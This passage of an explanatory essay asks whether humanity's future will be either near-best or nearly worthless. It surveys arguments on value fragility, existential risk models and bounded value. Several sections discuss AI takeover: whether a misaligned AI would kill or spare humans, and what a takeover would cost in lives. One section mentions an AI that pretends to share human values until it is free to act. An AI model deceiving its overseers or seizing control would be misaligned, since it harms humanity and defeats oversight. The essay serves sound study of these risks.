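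A LessWrong post, *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, traces this disagreement to the speed of development. A system that makes itself superintelligent through explosive self-modification is likely to become a maximiser. In a large economy where less single-minded AIs build their successors, buyers' demand for trust and reliability may steer development away from maximisers. Anyone who rejects a sudden intelligence explosion therefore has less reason to expect the kind of AI that the rest of Yudkowsky's argument describes.

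### Small errors in an AI's values

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claimed that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals inherited reliably and in detail from human morality. He would welcome a galactic civilisation whose members had pleasures he could not understand, but he thought it would come about only if something like human values guided the path to it.

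Yudkowsky argued by imagining minds that each lacked one human value. A mind that shared every human value except the dislike of repetition might replay a single perfect experience until the end of time. A mind that did not care whether its feelings corresponded to anything real might enjoy the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends while doing neither. A mind that did not value conscious experience might make genuine discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although he was not sure this was possible.

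In reply to the objection that any intelligent mind needs curiosity, Yudkowsky argued that most possible minds would explore only as much as was efficient and then repeat the best option they had found. He considered the human wish for novelty for its own sake an accident of evolution.

His examples show that a single omission could be ruinous, but he added that not every omission would be. It is also not obvious that the futures in his examples are all worthless. Carlsmith dislikes the idea of a universe of minds enjoying simulated lives, but much prefers it to a universe of paperclips. If that universe had even a tenth of the value of the best future, it would be an intermediate outcome.

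The pass-fail model also needs a threshold. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarised the Singularity Institute's view that an AI whose goal is "reasonably harmonious" with what humans want would change the world for the better, while one whose goal is not would essentially wipe humanity out, or worse. The summary does not specify how closely the goal must match what humans want to count as "reasonably harmonious".

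Grace treats alignment as a matter of degree. People would probably still hold somewhat different values after long reflection, so human values occupy a region rather than a single point. For any given person, a future controlled by an AI with values inside that region would be no worse, on average, than one controlled by other humans. A wider region includes values that are unattractive in themselves but that incentives can keep in check, as they do with most malicious people today.

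She also argues that an AI that learns from large amounts of data is unlikely to leave out a value entirely. A child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, and the result would no longer look like a face, but an image generator that has learned from many photographs hardly ever makes that mistake. People might similarly leave out boredom if they wrote down human values from memory, which Grace guesses was closer to the plan in 2009. A system that learns from data is more likely to get everything slightly wrong, and she could not think of a slight error of this kind that would be catastrophic.

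Carlsmith sets out the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument that slight errors in an AI's values would be catastrophic, known as extremal Goodhart. In this argument, the true value of a future and the AI's slightly wrong measure of it rise and fall together across familiar situations. A powerful optimiser will search far beyond those situations for the future that scores highest on its own measure. If the two are no longer related at that extreme, a top score gives no information about true value, and the chosen future is worth, on average, no more than a random arrangement of matter.

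One weakness in the comparison with faces is that an image generator produces typical faces, whereas an optimiser would look for whatever scored highest as a face, which might look nothing like one. But Carlsmith does not think the argument is conclusive, because someone still has to show when and why the two measures give different results.

He also points out that the argument applies to people as well as AI. Some of his own friends see nothing wrong with endless repetition of the best experience, or with simulated happiness. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky suggests, a future shaped by those friends would be almost worthless to Yudkowsky. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree on most everyday questions with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill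 the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians might define perfect pleasure slightly differently, and each would then regard the other's universe as a waste.

People might avoid this result if their values converged after enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls that a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He thinks that many people's values would lead to a far better future than one full of paperclips. If so, a future can be good by one person's values even when somewhat different values guide it, and the question is whether an AI's errors would be larger than the differences between people. Otherwise, an AI perfectly aligned with one person's values could still be a failure by almost everyone else's.

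There could be only two likely outcomes even if value is not fragile. Grace writes *d* for the distance between an AI's values and the human values its developers tried to teach it. She thinks *d* may be very small if training works as intended. But training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to share human values until it is free to act. In that case, *d* could be almost anything. If *d* is nearly always tiny or enormous, futures will divide into good and worthless ones, even though moderate errors would do only moderate harm.

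In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply that Grace's points either have answers in existing work or no longer apply if the case for AI risk is stated slightly differently. They argue that current alignment techniques are probably not enough to prevent an existential catastrophe. They could be right even if the two-outcome view is wrong, because catastrophe could be likely and the other possible outcomes could still vary widely.

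### Whether a misaligned AI would spare humans

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states the third premise in its most literal form. The host of the Clearer Thinking podcast asked Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whether superhuman AI would kill everyone. Soares said it would if people built it soon with "anything remotely like modern methods" and anything like their current understanding of AI.

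The AI could kill people without hating them, because they are made of matter that it could use for something else, and its industry might make the Earth uninhabitable. Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* compares humans with horses. Many horses that are no longer economically useful are still alive, but only because some people like having them around. An AI would spare people too if it liked having them around more than it liked whatever it could make from their bodies. Soares regards giving an AI that kind of concern as a large part of the alignment problem, and he does not think anyone is on track to solve it.

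Christiano replied in the comments that a powerful AI would give up almost nothing by sparing humans. Harvesting the living world for energy would speed up its growth only slightly. Killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, but a more advanced AI civilisation could use far less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it below one in a billion. Even a tiny preference about what happens to humans would therefore outweigh the gain from using their resources. An AI with a slight preference for human deaths could also satisfy it with few resources.

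In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans physically alive would delay an AI's industrial expansion, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. The AI would probably lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually obtain because of the delay. Greenblatt agrees with Soares that industrial expansion would cause extinction if the AI had no motive at all to keep people alive. He expects an AI takeover to kill many people but thinks it would probably not kill everyone.

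If an AI could reach 10²² star systems, a billionth of them would be ten trillion. A LessWrong comment, *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring" to "slight percentage of resources allocated"*, objects that caring slightly about something does not mean giving it a slight share of one's resources. An AI could prefer a living Earth to a dead one and still give up the living Earth for ten trillion more star systems.

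A reply in the same discussion accepts the point but describes an AI that makes this choice as not caring enough about humans to give up a billionth of its resources for them. It adds that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour the creatures who were using the matter first. Humans also have other kinds of motive, so an AI that had learned from human behaviour might have them too.

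The outcome therefore depends largely on how an AI's concern for people grows with the resources at stake. If the AI values its other goals on a linear scale, the prospect of trillions of star systems will outweigh a small, fixed concern for humans. But if it sets aside even a trillionth of its resources for people, they would receive ten billion star systems, more than one for every person now alive.

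Survival on those terms could be very good for the people who survived. But an AI that wanted humans to exist might have other preferences about how they lived, and could keep a small number of them in conditions they hated. Billions of people could also die during a takeover even if the AI later treated the survivors well.

### Whether an aligned superintelligence settles everything else

A good future has to last. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows how much depends on this, using a model from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Suppose that every century humanity survives has value *v*, that every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and that nothing after extinction has any value. The expected value of the future is then:

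*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk is 20% per century, the whole future is worth only 4*v*, the same as four centuries. If the risk is 0.1%, it is worth 999*v*.

Under constant risk, the distribution also has no second peak at long futures. The probability of surviving exactly *n* centuries is *r*(1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is highest at *n* = 0 and falls steadily as *n* grows. With a 20% risk per century, humanity has a 20% chance of surviving no further centuries, a 16% chance of surviving exactly one and a 12.8% chance of surviving exactly two.

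An aligned superintelligence that only made the world much safer would not change this conclusion. If it permanently cut the risk from 20% to 2% per century, the future would be worth 49*v*. That is about twelve times its previous value, but tiny compared with the value of the futures of billions of years that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had in mind. For humanity to have even a 50% chance of lasting a billion years, the average risk would have to be below about 7 in 100 million per century.

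Making each century more valuable than the last raises the value of the future less than one might expect. If value grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, the future is worth 20*v* at a constant 20% risk per century. If value grows with the square of time, it is worth 180*v*.

The good outcome therefore needs what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, on which risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries at risk *r*, after which the risk falls permanently to *q*. The expected value is:

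[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] × *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* + (1 − *r*)ᴺ × *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*

The result depends on both the length of the dangerous period and the later risk. With a 20% risk during the dangerous period, the formula gives these values:

| Length of dangerous period | Chance of surviving it | Value if later risk is 1% | Value if later risk is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 80% | 80*v* | 800*v* |
| 5 centuries | 33% | 35*v* | 330*v* |
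| 10 centuries | 11% | 14*v* | 111*v* |
| 20 centuries | 1% | 5*v* | 15*v* |

Yudkowsky's picture is an extreme case in which the dangerous period ends when someone builds a friendly superintelligence, and the later risk is close to zero. In that case, Thorstad's model produces two groups of futures, one that ends early and one that lasts almost indefinitely. Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. His model shows how far the risk would have to fall, but it does not show that he is right, because its results depend on the numbers one chooses.

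In *Charting the precipice* (2023), David Bernard of the research organisation Rethink Priorities divided the case for a vast and valuable future after aligned AI into 18 premises and suggested that their combined probability might be low. He gave no probability for any single premise and presented the list as a first attempt.

Several of the alternatives Bernard describes are neither utopias nor quick disasters. AI might make people richer without making them safer. It might speed up other dangerous technologies, such as bioengineering. People might never settle space, for physical or political reasons. Political obstacles might prevent an aligned AI from ending the suffering of farmed and wild animals, and he thinks this could make the future worse than extinction.

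Someone who shares Yudkowsky's expectations can answer that these cases underestimate a superintelligent singleton, which could prevent anyone from making biological weapons and would not be held back by politics. But this answer makes the fourth premise depend on the first. If many aligned AIs serve different owners and none of them controls the world, each could do exactly what its owner wants while the owners fight wars or build weapons.

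Alignment also does not determine what people will ask an AI to do, and its designers may want wealth or national power. In the case Lovre describes, where alignment is easy and goals are modest, the AI would be technically aligned but the outcome would fall far short of the best feasible future.

### What the two-outcome conclusion needs

The conclusion requires some version of the premise about one decisive event. If agents with good goals and agents with worthless goals divide the universe between them, the outcome is intermediate on a linear scale. Nearly all resources must end up serving goals that are nearly all good or nearly all worthless, though this could happen without a single ruler.

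The argument also works only if small errors are ruinous, or if an AI's errors would nearly always be either very small or very large. Grace's deceptive system is a possible reason to expect the second. But examples about boredom can't show whether training tends to produce either such systems or well-aligned ones, with little in between, because that is a question about machine learning.

If value grows in proportion to resources, the argument does not need the premise that a misaligned AI leaves humans nothing. A future in which humans kept only the Earth would be almost worthless on that scale, so Christiano and Greenblatt could be right about survival without adding an intermediate outcome. The premise matters much more if value has a low upper limit, and to people alive today.

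The good outcome requires an aligned superintelligence to reduce all other existential risks to almost nothing and keep them there. Otherwise, the future would probably end too early to achieve most of its possible value, measured on a linear scale. Whether a lasting future would also be near-best depends on Yudkowsky's claim that all sufficiently good goals lead to roughly equally good results.

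## Are all surviving futures either near-best or nearly worthless?

If Yudkowsky is right about sufficiently good goals, any future that avoids catastrophe will be close to the best possible. *Beyond Existential Risk* examines three arguments that might support this conclusion, or at least Dichotomy, the claim that the value of the future is very strongly bimodal whatever people do. Surviving societies might converge on the best way of living, value might have a ceiling that most of these societies would nearly reach, or the best uses of resources might be so good that everything else is worth almost nothing by comparison.

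### Convergence on the best society

Bostrom suggested in his reply to Beckstead that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that any civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1% of possible value would go on to achieve 90%. They compare this to an object passing a planet, which is either pulled in by the planet's gravity or escapes. Similarly, societies above some ethical threshold would drift towards the best form, and those below it would drift towards worthlessness.

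In an extreme version of this view, almost every civilisation that survives reaches the same outcome. People might all discover what is morally right and act on it, or competition between cultures might push every society into a single form. With competition, the distribution of outcomes would have two peaks, one at extinction and one at the kind of society that always wins, but that society could be far worse than a near-best future.

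The paper's counterexample is an immortal dictator who controls the world. The dictator has no rivals, so the future depends on what the dictator wants. The dictator might never find out what is good, or might find out and not care. Even if nobody can recognise the good without wanting to pursue it, the dictator could refuse to hear moral arguments to keep their present preferences. Societies without a dictator can also miss the best outcome, because their members are mistaken or selfish or because their predecessors' decisions limit what they can do.

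A more careful argument for convergence starts from how people's spending changes as they get richer. Suppose a person's preferences have this form:

*U = f(x) + g(y)*

Here *x* is spending on oneself and *y* is spending on moral goods. The function *f* flattens out, because a tenth house adds less than a first, while *g* is roughly linear. If *f(x)* = ln *x* and *g(y)* = *y*/1,000, an extra unit of selfish spending adds 1/*x* and an extra unit of moral spending adds 1/1,000, so a person keeps the first 1,000 units and gives away the rest. Someone with 1,000 units gives nothing, but someone with a billion gives 99.9999%. Someone with a billion who cared a thousand times less about moral goods would still give away 99.9%. Future people could be far richer than anyone today, so nearly all resources might go to moral goods even if people care about them only weakly.

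The formula shows that resources go to preferences that do not level off, and these need not be moral ones. Some people might want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems as a hobby. Others might want to be richer than everyone else. That wish levels off for any one person once they are the richest, but a population in which everyone has it can absorb unlimited resources. Moral preferences can also be mistaken. MacAskill and Assadi imagine people spending their fortunes on endless temples to a favoured god.

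Readers debated the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, in response to *Against Maxipok*, a summary by Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper. One commenter argued that people who want to do whatever is right can pool their evidence, and that theorems about rational agreement suggest their moral views will then converge. By contrast, someone who simply wants to help chickens and someone who simply wants to help cows will keep disagreeing however much evidence they share. The standard theorems assume that everyone starts with the same prior beliefs, which is doubtful in ethics, and people who agree can all be wrong. Still, if most people in power wanted to do whatever is right, the futures they might create could resemble one another more than the dictator example suggests.

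### Bounded value

Near-best futures would be easy to reach if value had a low upper limit. If value is a bounded function of total wellbeing, and a modest civilisation already comes close to that limit, then humanity either dies out soon or achieves nearly as much value as it could have.

The common-sense utopia, a future with a hundred billion happy and free people, makes it attractive to think that there is a ceiling on how valuable a future can be. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare a guarantee of this utopia with a gamble that offers a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. They find the guarantee much more appealing intuitively, but end up thinking that this intuition is mistaken.

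A ceiling also avoids some paradoxes. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2 units if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds one unit to the expected payoff, so the total is infinite, and someone who values payoffs linearly should give up any finite amount to play. With a ceiling, there is a limit to how much someone should give up.

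However, the ceiling supports Dichotomy only if it falls within a fairly narrow range. It must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to come near it. But if the present world were already near it, surviving for billions of years would add little, and there would be no special reason to care about the very long-term future.

On a bounded scale, how much good an action does depends on how close the universe already is to the ceiling, and therefore on how well ancient societies lived and whether happy aliens exist. MacAskill and Assadi think it absurd that these facts should affect what people ought to do today.

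If there are many aliens, the ceiling makes little practical difference anyway. Call the value-relevant wellbeing elsewhere in the universe *B*, and the amount humans add *d*. When *d* is tiny compared with *B*:

*f(B + d) − f(B) ≈ f′(B) × d*

The scale is bounded for the universe as a whole, but its slope *f′(B)* is practically constant over the range that humans can affect. Using half of the reachable resources well therefore achieves about half as much as using all of them well.

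Someone could avoid this by counting only the difference that humans make and putting the ceiling on that. But that can mean choosing an option that is worse for the universe. Suppose aliens will produce either 0 or 10 units of value, with equal probability. Under one plan, humans add 5 units in either case, making the total 5 or 15. Under another, they add 16 if the aliens produce nothing and destroy 4 if the aliens produce 10, making the total 16 or 6. The second plan is better for the universe, since it gives equal chances of 6 and 16 instead of 5 and 15. Yet if human gains above about 5 units don't count, the first plan looks better, because the second plan's possible loss still counts.

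Another difficulty, which Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) identify in *No Easy Eutopia*, is how to combine good and bad things. If *g* is the quantity of good things and *b* is the quantity of bad things, a view can bound the value of each separately, as *f(g) + h(b)*, where *h(b)* is negative, or subtract *b* from *g* and bound the value of the difference, as *f(g − b)*.

Suppose a view bounds the value of good and bad things separately. Suppose also that one star system of happy people has half the maximum possible value, and one star system of suffering is equally bad. If a civilisation fills all 10²² reachable star systems and devotes just one part in 10²² of its resources to causing suffering, it still creates a whole star system of suffering. That suffering cancels half of the maximum value, so this almost perfect civilisation achieves only about half of what it could.

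Subtracting first avoids that result but creates another problem. If a million galaxies of happiness exactly cancel out a million galaxies of suffering, the future is no better than extinction. Adding a common-sense utopia around a single star would then make the future mostly great, and it is hard to believe that so small a change could matter so much.

| View of value | Would most surviving futures be near-best? |
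|---|---|
| Linear in resources | No, because a near-best future must use almost all resources almost ideally |
| Ceiling on the value of the whole universe | No, because the scale is almost linear for what humans can change |
| Low ceiling on humanity's contribution, with good and bad bounded separately | Only if they contained almost nothing bad |
| Low ceiling on humanity's contribution, with bad subtracted from good first | Plausibly, if the good clearly outweighed the bad |

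In the discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a commenter suggested multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off. Adding one happy star system to countless others would then hardly change the total. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed such a view, and agreed that it avoids the problem with the cancelling galaxies. The view would still have to ignore the rest of the universe to avoid being nearly linear, and it makes distant facts relevant to present choices.

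Bounded views also have trouble with very bad futures. If there is no limit to how bad a future can be, as the infernotopia suggests, making a terrible future somewhat less terrible could matter as much as avoiding extinction.

The lack of a floor on value can even make human survival look undesirable. If the common-sense utopia is close to the ceiling, a universe full of suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. Survival would then have negative expected value if the chance of such a universe were greater than about 1 in 10²². A forum commenter thought vast numbers of miserable lives unlikely, except where suffering was created deliberately as a threat, because beings who preferred death could end their lives. But animals and digital beings under someone else's control might not have that choice, and the chance of such a universe would have to be extraordinarily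 small for his objection to succeed.

### The extremity of the best

MacAskill and Assadi also examine a claim they call Extremity of the Best, which doesn't depend on convergence or a ceiling. They use "valorium" for whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be the computer hardware that generates the most pleasure per joule. A civilisation that filled the universe with valorium would create an enormously good future. If everything else is thousands of times less efficient, a civilisation that used its resources any other way would create almost no value by comparison.

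The precise claim concerns the uses of resources that future people are likely to choose, assuming humanity does not soon die out. Efficiency means moral value per unit of resources. One group contains the uses that are at least 90% as efficient as the best use. A comparison group contains all other uses with positive value, except those that are at least 90% as efficient as the 99.9th percentile. Extremity of the Best is true if:

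*average efficiency of the comparison group < average efficiency of the best group ÷ 1,000*

If the best uses of matter produced an average of 1,000 units of value per tonne, ordinary worthwhile uses would have to average less than 1.

Almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, but this makes the view sound more plausible than it is, because people will not choose arrangements at random. The paper makes a comparison with cars. Almost no arrangement of matter is a working car, yet General Motors can be expected to make working cars. Some future people will probably try to do as much good as they can, which makes highly efficient uses of matter more likely than a random search would suggest.

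Many quantities, including wealth and city size, have heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few cases are far larger than the rest. That pattern alone would not establish a thousandfold difference. Efficiency can be negative, which rules out the most familiar heavy-tailed distributions in their usual form. It also has an upper limit, since a given amount of matter and energy can support only a limited amount of computation. Whether the gap is a factor of ten or ten thousand depends on how high that limit is and how quickly the tail thins out.

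Some evidence comes from people's reports of intense experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky said a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy could be worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both were exaggerating. In a preliminary survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, and many gave much higher ratios.

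Those answers would imply a very heavy tail if people could measure intensity accurately. In a Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy tails, the highest value is at least double the second-highest more than half the time only if the tail is so heavy that the average is infinite. But people probably cannot put reliable numbers on such comparisons, so the survey is weak evidence for any particular ratio.

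Research on perception suggests lighter tails. Under a Weber-Fechner law, which roughly describes the perception of light, sound and weight, the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the physical stimulus:

*S = k* ln(*I*/*I₀*)

*I* is the intensity of the stimulus, *I₀* is the weakest intensity a person can detect, and *k* is a constant. Each doubling of the stimulus adds the same amount of sensation, so ten doublings from the threshold, a factor of 1,024, produce only ten times the sensation of one. There is some evidence that pleasant feelings follow a similar law.

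But such a law could hold within each kind of experience while some kinds are far more intense than others. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn baby, while holding a baby is many times better than eating ice cream. Russell compared love with the rest of life, and Dostoevsky did the same with epileptic bliss, so their reports fit this pattern.

MacAskill and Assadi also use choices between imaginary lives. One option is ten years as good as the best experiences of a person's life. The other is three days of the best experience possible for any being, then neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. The first option seems better, or at least not clearly worse. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, so preferring the first option implies that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best human experience.

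People may be unable to imagine how good experience could become. Humans did not evolve to be happy. A predator can end an animal's chance of reproducing within minutes, but nothing good can help it as much in so short a time. This may be why extreme pain comes more easily than extreme joy. Beings with a different history or design might feel joy as intense as the worst human pain.

The comparison is even harder if pleasure is not all that matters. If wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, the comparison depends on whether a being with much stronger desires gains more from satisfying them. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset.

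MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about Extremity of the Best. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more confident that efficiency has a heavy tail, but they need only the much weaker claim that a small fraction of likely uses are more than half as efficient as the best. That claim would be true if typical uses were 5% as efficient as the best, but such uses would still be fifty times better than Extremity of the Best allows.

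### Dividing the universe

Even if the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than ordinary ones, different groups may use their resources differently. Suppose four groups divide everything that a civilisation from Earth can reach, and measure value on a linear scale on which the best future is worth 1:

| Group | Share of resources | Value per unit, compared with the best use | Contribution |
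|---|---|---|---|
| Does as much good as possible | 30% | 1 | 0.3000 |
| Spends half on doing good and half on its own comfort | 20% | 0.5005 | 0.1001 |
| Spends everything on its own comfort | 40% | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| Builds monuments that benefit nobody | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **0.4005** |

The future is worth about 40% of the best one, even though every use of resources is either ideal or nearly worthless. It could still have an intermediate value if some groups converged, as long as others never did. If the group that builds monuments instead caused suffering, and each unit of its resources did as much harm as the best use does good, the total would fall to about 30%.

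People could also change the result gradually. Moving one percentage point of resources from the comfort-seeking group to the group that does as much good as possible would raise the total by about 0.01. That is an enormous gain on the linear scale, though nobody would say such a small transfer averted an existential catastrophe.

If there is a low limit to how good a future can be, a small share of resources controlled by a group with good values might be enough for a near-best future, so dividing resources would do less harm. But this holds only if the other groups do not cause much suffering. If there is no limit to how bad a future can be, a divided future could be anywhere from fairly good to almost as bad as possible.

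In the forum discussion, one commenter argued that division could actually support Dichotomy. If there are vast numbers of groups, their differences will average out, so most surviving futures will have similar totals. The mathematics supports this if the groups are independent. Suppose each of *N* equal groups has a probability *p* of using its resources ideally and otherwise produces nothing. The total has an average of *p* and a standard deviation of:

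√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

With *p* = 30% and four groups, the standard deviation is about 23 percentage points, so futures vary widely. With 10,000 groups it is less than half a percentage point, and nearly all futures are worth close to 30% of the best one.

That would produce one peak for extinction and another for survival, but the survival peak would be an intermediate outcome. It could also move, whereas Dichotomy requires the peaks to stay where they are whatever people do. For example, a change in culture or institutions that raised *p* from 30% to 40% would raise nearly every surviving future by ten percentage points. And groups from the same civilisation are unlikely to be independent, because they may inherit the same mistakes.

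### Uncertainty about what is valuable

Nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a ceiling or how good the best experiences could be. MacAskill and Assadi argue that this uncertainty usually counts against Dichotomy, because averaging a two-peaked distribution with one that lacks two peaks adds probability to the outcomes between the peaks.

Suppose someone is 50% confident in a theory that every future has either less than 10% or more than 90% of the maximum value, and 50% confident in a theory that the value is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100% of the maximum. The second theory implies an 80% chance of a value between 10% and 90%, so their overall probability of a future in that range is 40%. To bring it below 5%, they would have to be nearly 94% confident in the first theory.

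This calculation assumes that both theories measure value on the same scale. If the best future is worth 1,000 on the two-peaked theory but only 1 on the other, the futures the other theory puts in the middle are close to zero on the combined scale, and two peaks remain. MacAskill and Assadi therefore ask whether the stakes are higher if Dichotomy is true.

One possible argument for convergence is that societies fail to converge only if there are no objective moral truths, and that little is at stake in that case. MacAskill and Assadi reply that moral truths might exist without future people following them. For example, people who expected a moral argument to change their minds could irrevocably commit their resources to some other purpose before hearing it. A forum commenter questioned whether less would be at stake without objective moral truths. Many philosophers who deny that such truths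 exist still think people ought to help the poor.

Comparing a bounded view with an unbounded one requires a common unit. One way to set the unit is to assume that the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes, or between the best outcome and zero, is the same size on both views. Another is to assume this about some ordinary difference, such as how much worse the world is if someone stubs a toe. MacAskill and Assadi consider five such methods, and none makes the best future more valuable on the bounded view than on the unbounded one.

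Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much the choice of method can matter. Suppose someone divides their confidence equally between an unbounded view, on which the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best future, and two bounded views, on which it is worth 0.8. If the gap in value between extinction and the best future is the same size on all three views, the utopia's average value is about 0.53. But this method would also, strangely, have cut the unbounded view's weight in ordinary decisions by a factor of over a billion when astronomers began to realise, in the 1920s, that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Other methods give the unbounded view much more influence, which pushes the utopia's average value towards zero.

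The case for higher stakes is strongest for Extremity of the Best, because some methods of comparison make the best future more valuable if that view is true. But the same reasoning favours still more extreme views. Suppose someone thinks that the best use of resources is probably ten times as good as ordinary uses, but might be a thousand or a hundred thousand times as good. Each step multiplies the stakes by a hundred. If the probability falls by a smaller factor at each step, the more extreme view always counts for more, and there is no obvious place to stop. The expected value of the best use then has no finite limit, as in the St Petersburg game, which suggests that something is wrong with the method.

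### A narrow target without a second peak

Good futures may still be unlikely even though these arguments fail. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve even half the value of the best feasible one. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

They point out that on most moral views, the present world is deeply flawed, though the reasons differ. Farms keep tens of billions of animals in misery every year, millions of children die of preventable diseases, and many religious people think most of humanity follows the wrong faith. Wealth and technology have not corrected these failings, and a richer future could have new ones that its inhabitants do not notice.

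On many questions about the future, no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view. Digital beings, for example, might greatly outnumber biological ones. If people own them as they own software today, most minds could live far worse lives than they might have had. If digital beings get full voting rights, they could soon control society, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance. People could also misunderstand wellbeing. A universe of blissful minds without knowledge or friendship would be a terrible waste if those things matter in themselves, but a universe of scholars and artists would waste resources if only pleasure matters.

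Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future might be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so that a very low score on one ruins the whole. In their simplest model, each factor is independent and equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. With *n* factors, the average value of the future is (1/2)ⁿ, although the average factor still scores one half. For five factors the average value is about 0.03. The 99.9th percentile, which they treat as the best feasible future in this example, is about 0.48. Measured against that future, the model gives:

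| Value compared with the best feasible future | Share of futures |
|---|---|
| Less than 10% | 81% |
| 10% to 50% | 18% |
| 50% to 90% | 1.4% |
| More than 90% | 0.2% |

The model assigns a low probability to a near-best future, but its distribution has one peak rather than two. The probability density is highest near zero and falls steadily toward the best futures, leaving a long tail. Almost a fifth of the model's futures are in the range from 10% to 50%, far more than are near-best.

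A future near the bottom of this scale need not be bleak. Moorhouse notes in the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that the common-sense utopia might have only a tiny fraction of the best future's value and still be wildly better than the world today.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. In the discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, Carl Shulman argued that if many factors can go wrong separately, fixing one will still leave the future close to worthless. Most of the value therefore lies in futures where better knowledge, bargaining and wealth tend to make all the factors go right together. MacAskill agreed that this would be true with a hundred factors, but said it might not be with five.

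If the five factors always had the same score, the average value would rise from about 0.03 to 0.17, even though the factors' average score would not change. The chance of achieving more than half of the maximum would rise from less than 0.1% to about 13%. Values near zero would still be the most likely. A second peak in probability near the maximum would appear only if something also pushed the shared score towards 1, such as a civilisation that deliberately worked out what was best and acted on it.

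Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers whether future people could reach the best outcome by aiming at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers aim to build them. Likewise, the best outcome need not be unlikely just because the target is narrow. But if the target is very narrow, shared human preferences are probably not enough to lead everyone to it. Something about the world would have to draw different minds to the same values, such as much stronger arguments for the correct moral view than for its rivals. In an illustrative calculation that assumes such broad convergence, the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is still only 10% of the value of the best future.

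A forum commenter thought that almost everything depends on whether humanity goes through a comprehensive process of reflection before deciding what to do with its resources. Jordan Arel, who researches such processes under the name "deep reflection", cites a long period of collective deliberation and Yudkowsky's proposal to work out what people would want if they knew more as examples. The commenter expected a future without such a process to be worth little more than zero, because humanity could get so many separate considerations wrong. If the process did take place, he expected at least the resources it governed to be put to nearly their best use.

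This view is close to Dichotomy for each parcel of resources, but not for the future as a whole. If reflection determined how people used 40% of resources and the rest produced almost nothing, the future would be worth about 40% of the best one. The commenter hoped for a "grand bargain" between people who would follow the results of reflection and those who would not. The distribution of outcomes would have two peaks only if such bargains were rare and one side nearly always took almost everything.

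### A weaker form of Dichotomy

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had earlier worked with Ord on defining existential catastrophe, thought that MacAskill and Assadi had chosen an implausibly strong claim to attack. He doubted that Bostrom would have accepted it either, according to *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*. He found a weaker claim more attractive, that most things that could be permanently fixed in ways that predictably move humanity away from the best outcomes would leave the future with less than 10% of the value it would otherwise have had. On this view, fixing any of those things would itself count as an existential catastrophe.

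The weaker claim allows for exceptions. Cotton-Barratt accepted one example, in which the universe is divided evenly between a civilisation that would use it well and one that would not. The claim also leaves open how good the future would be if no permanent mistake occurred. Surviving futures could therefore vary widely in value even if most permanent mistakes were catastrophic.

Whether most permanent mistakes would do that much damage depends on how many important features of the future they affect. Suppose a mistake multiplies the future's value by a separate random number between 0 and 1 for each feature it affects. The chance of losing more than 90% of the value is then 10% if the mistake affects one feature, about 33% if it affects two, and about 60% if it affects three. In this model, the weaker claim is true if typical mistakes affect at least three features, as a permanent tyranny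 might, but false if they usually affect only one or two. A law that gave digital beings too few rights, or a slightly unfair division of space, could be permanent and still leave most of the value intact.

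## Mediocre and mixed futures

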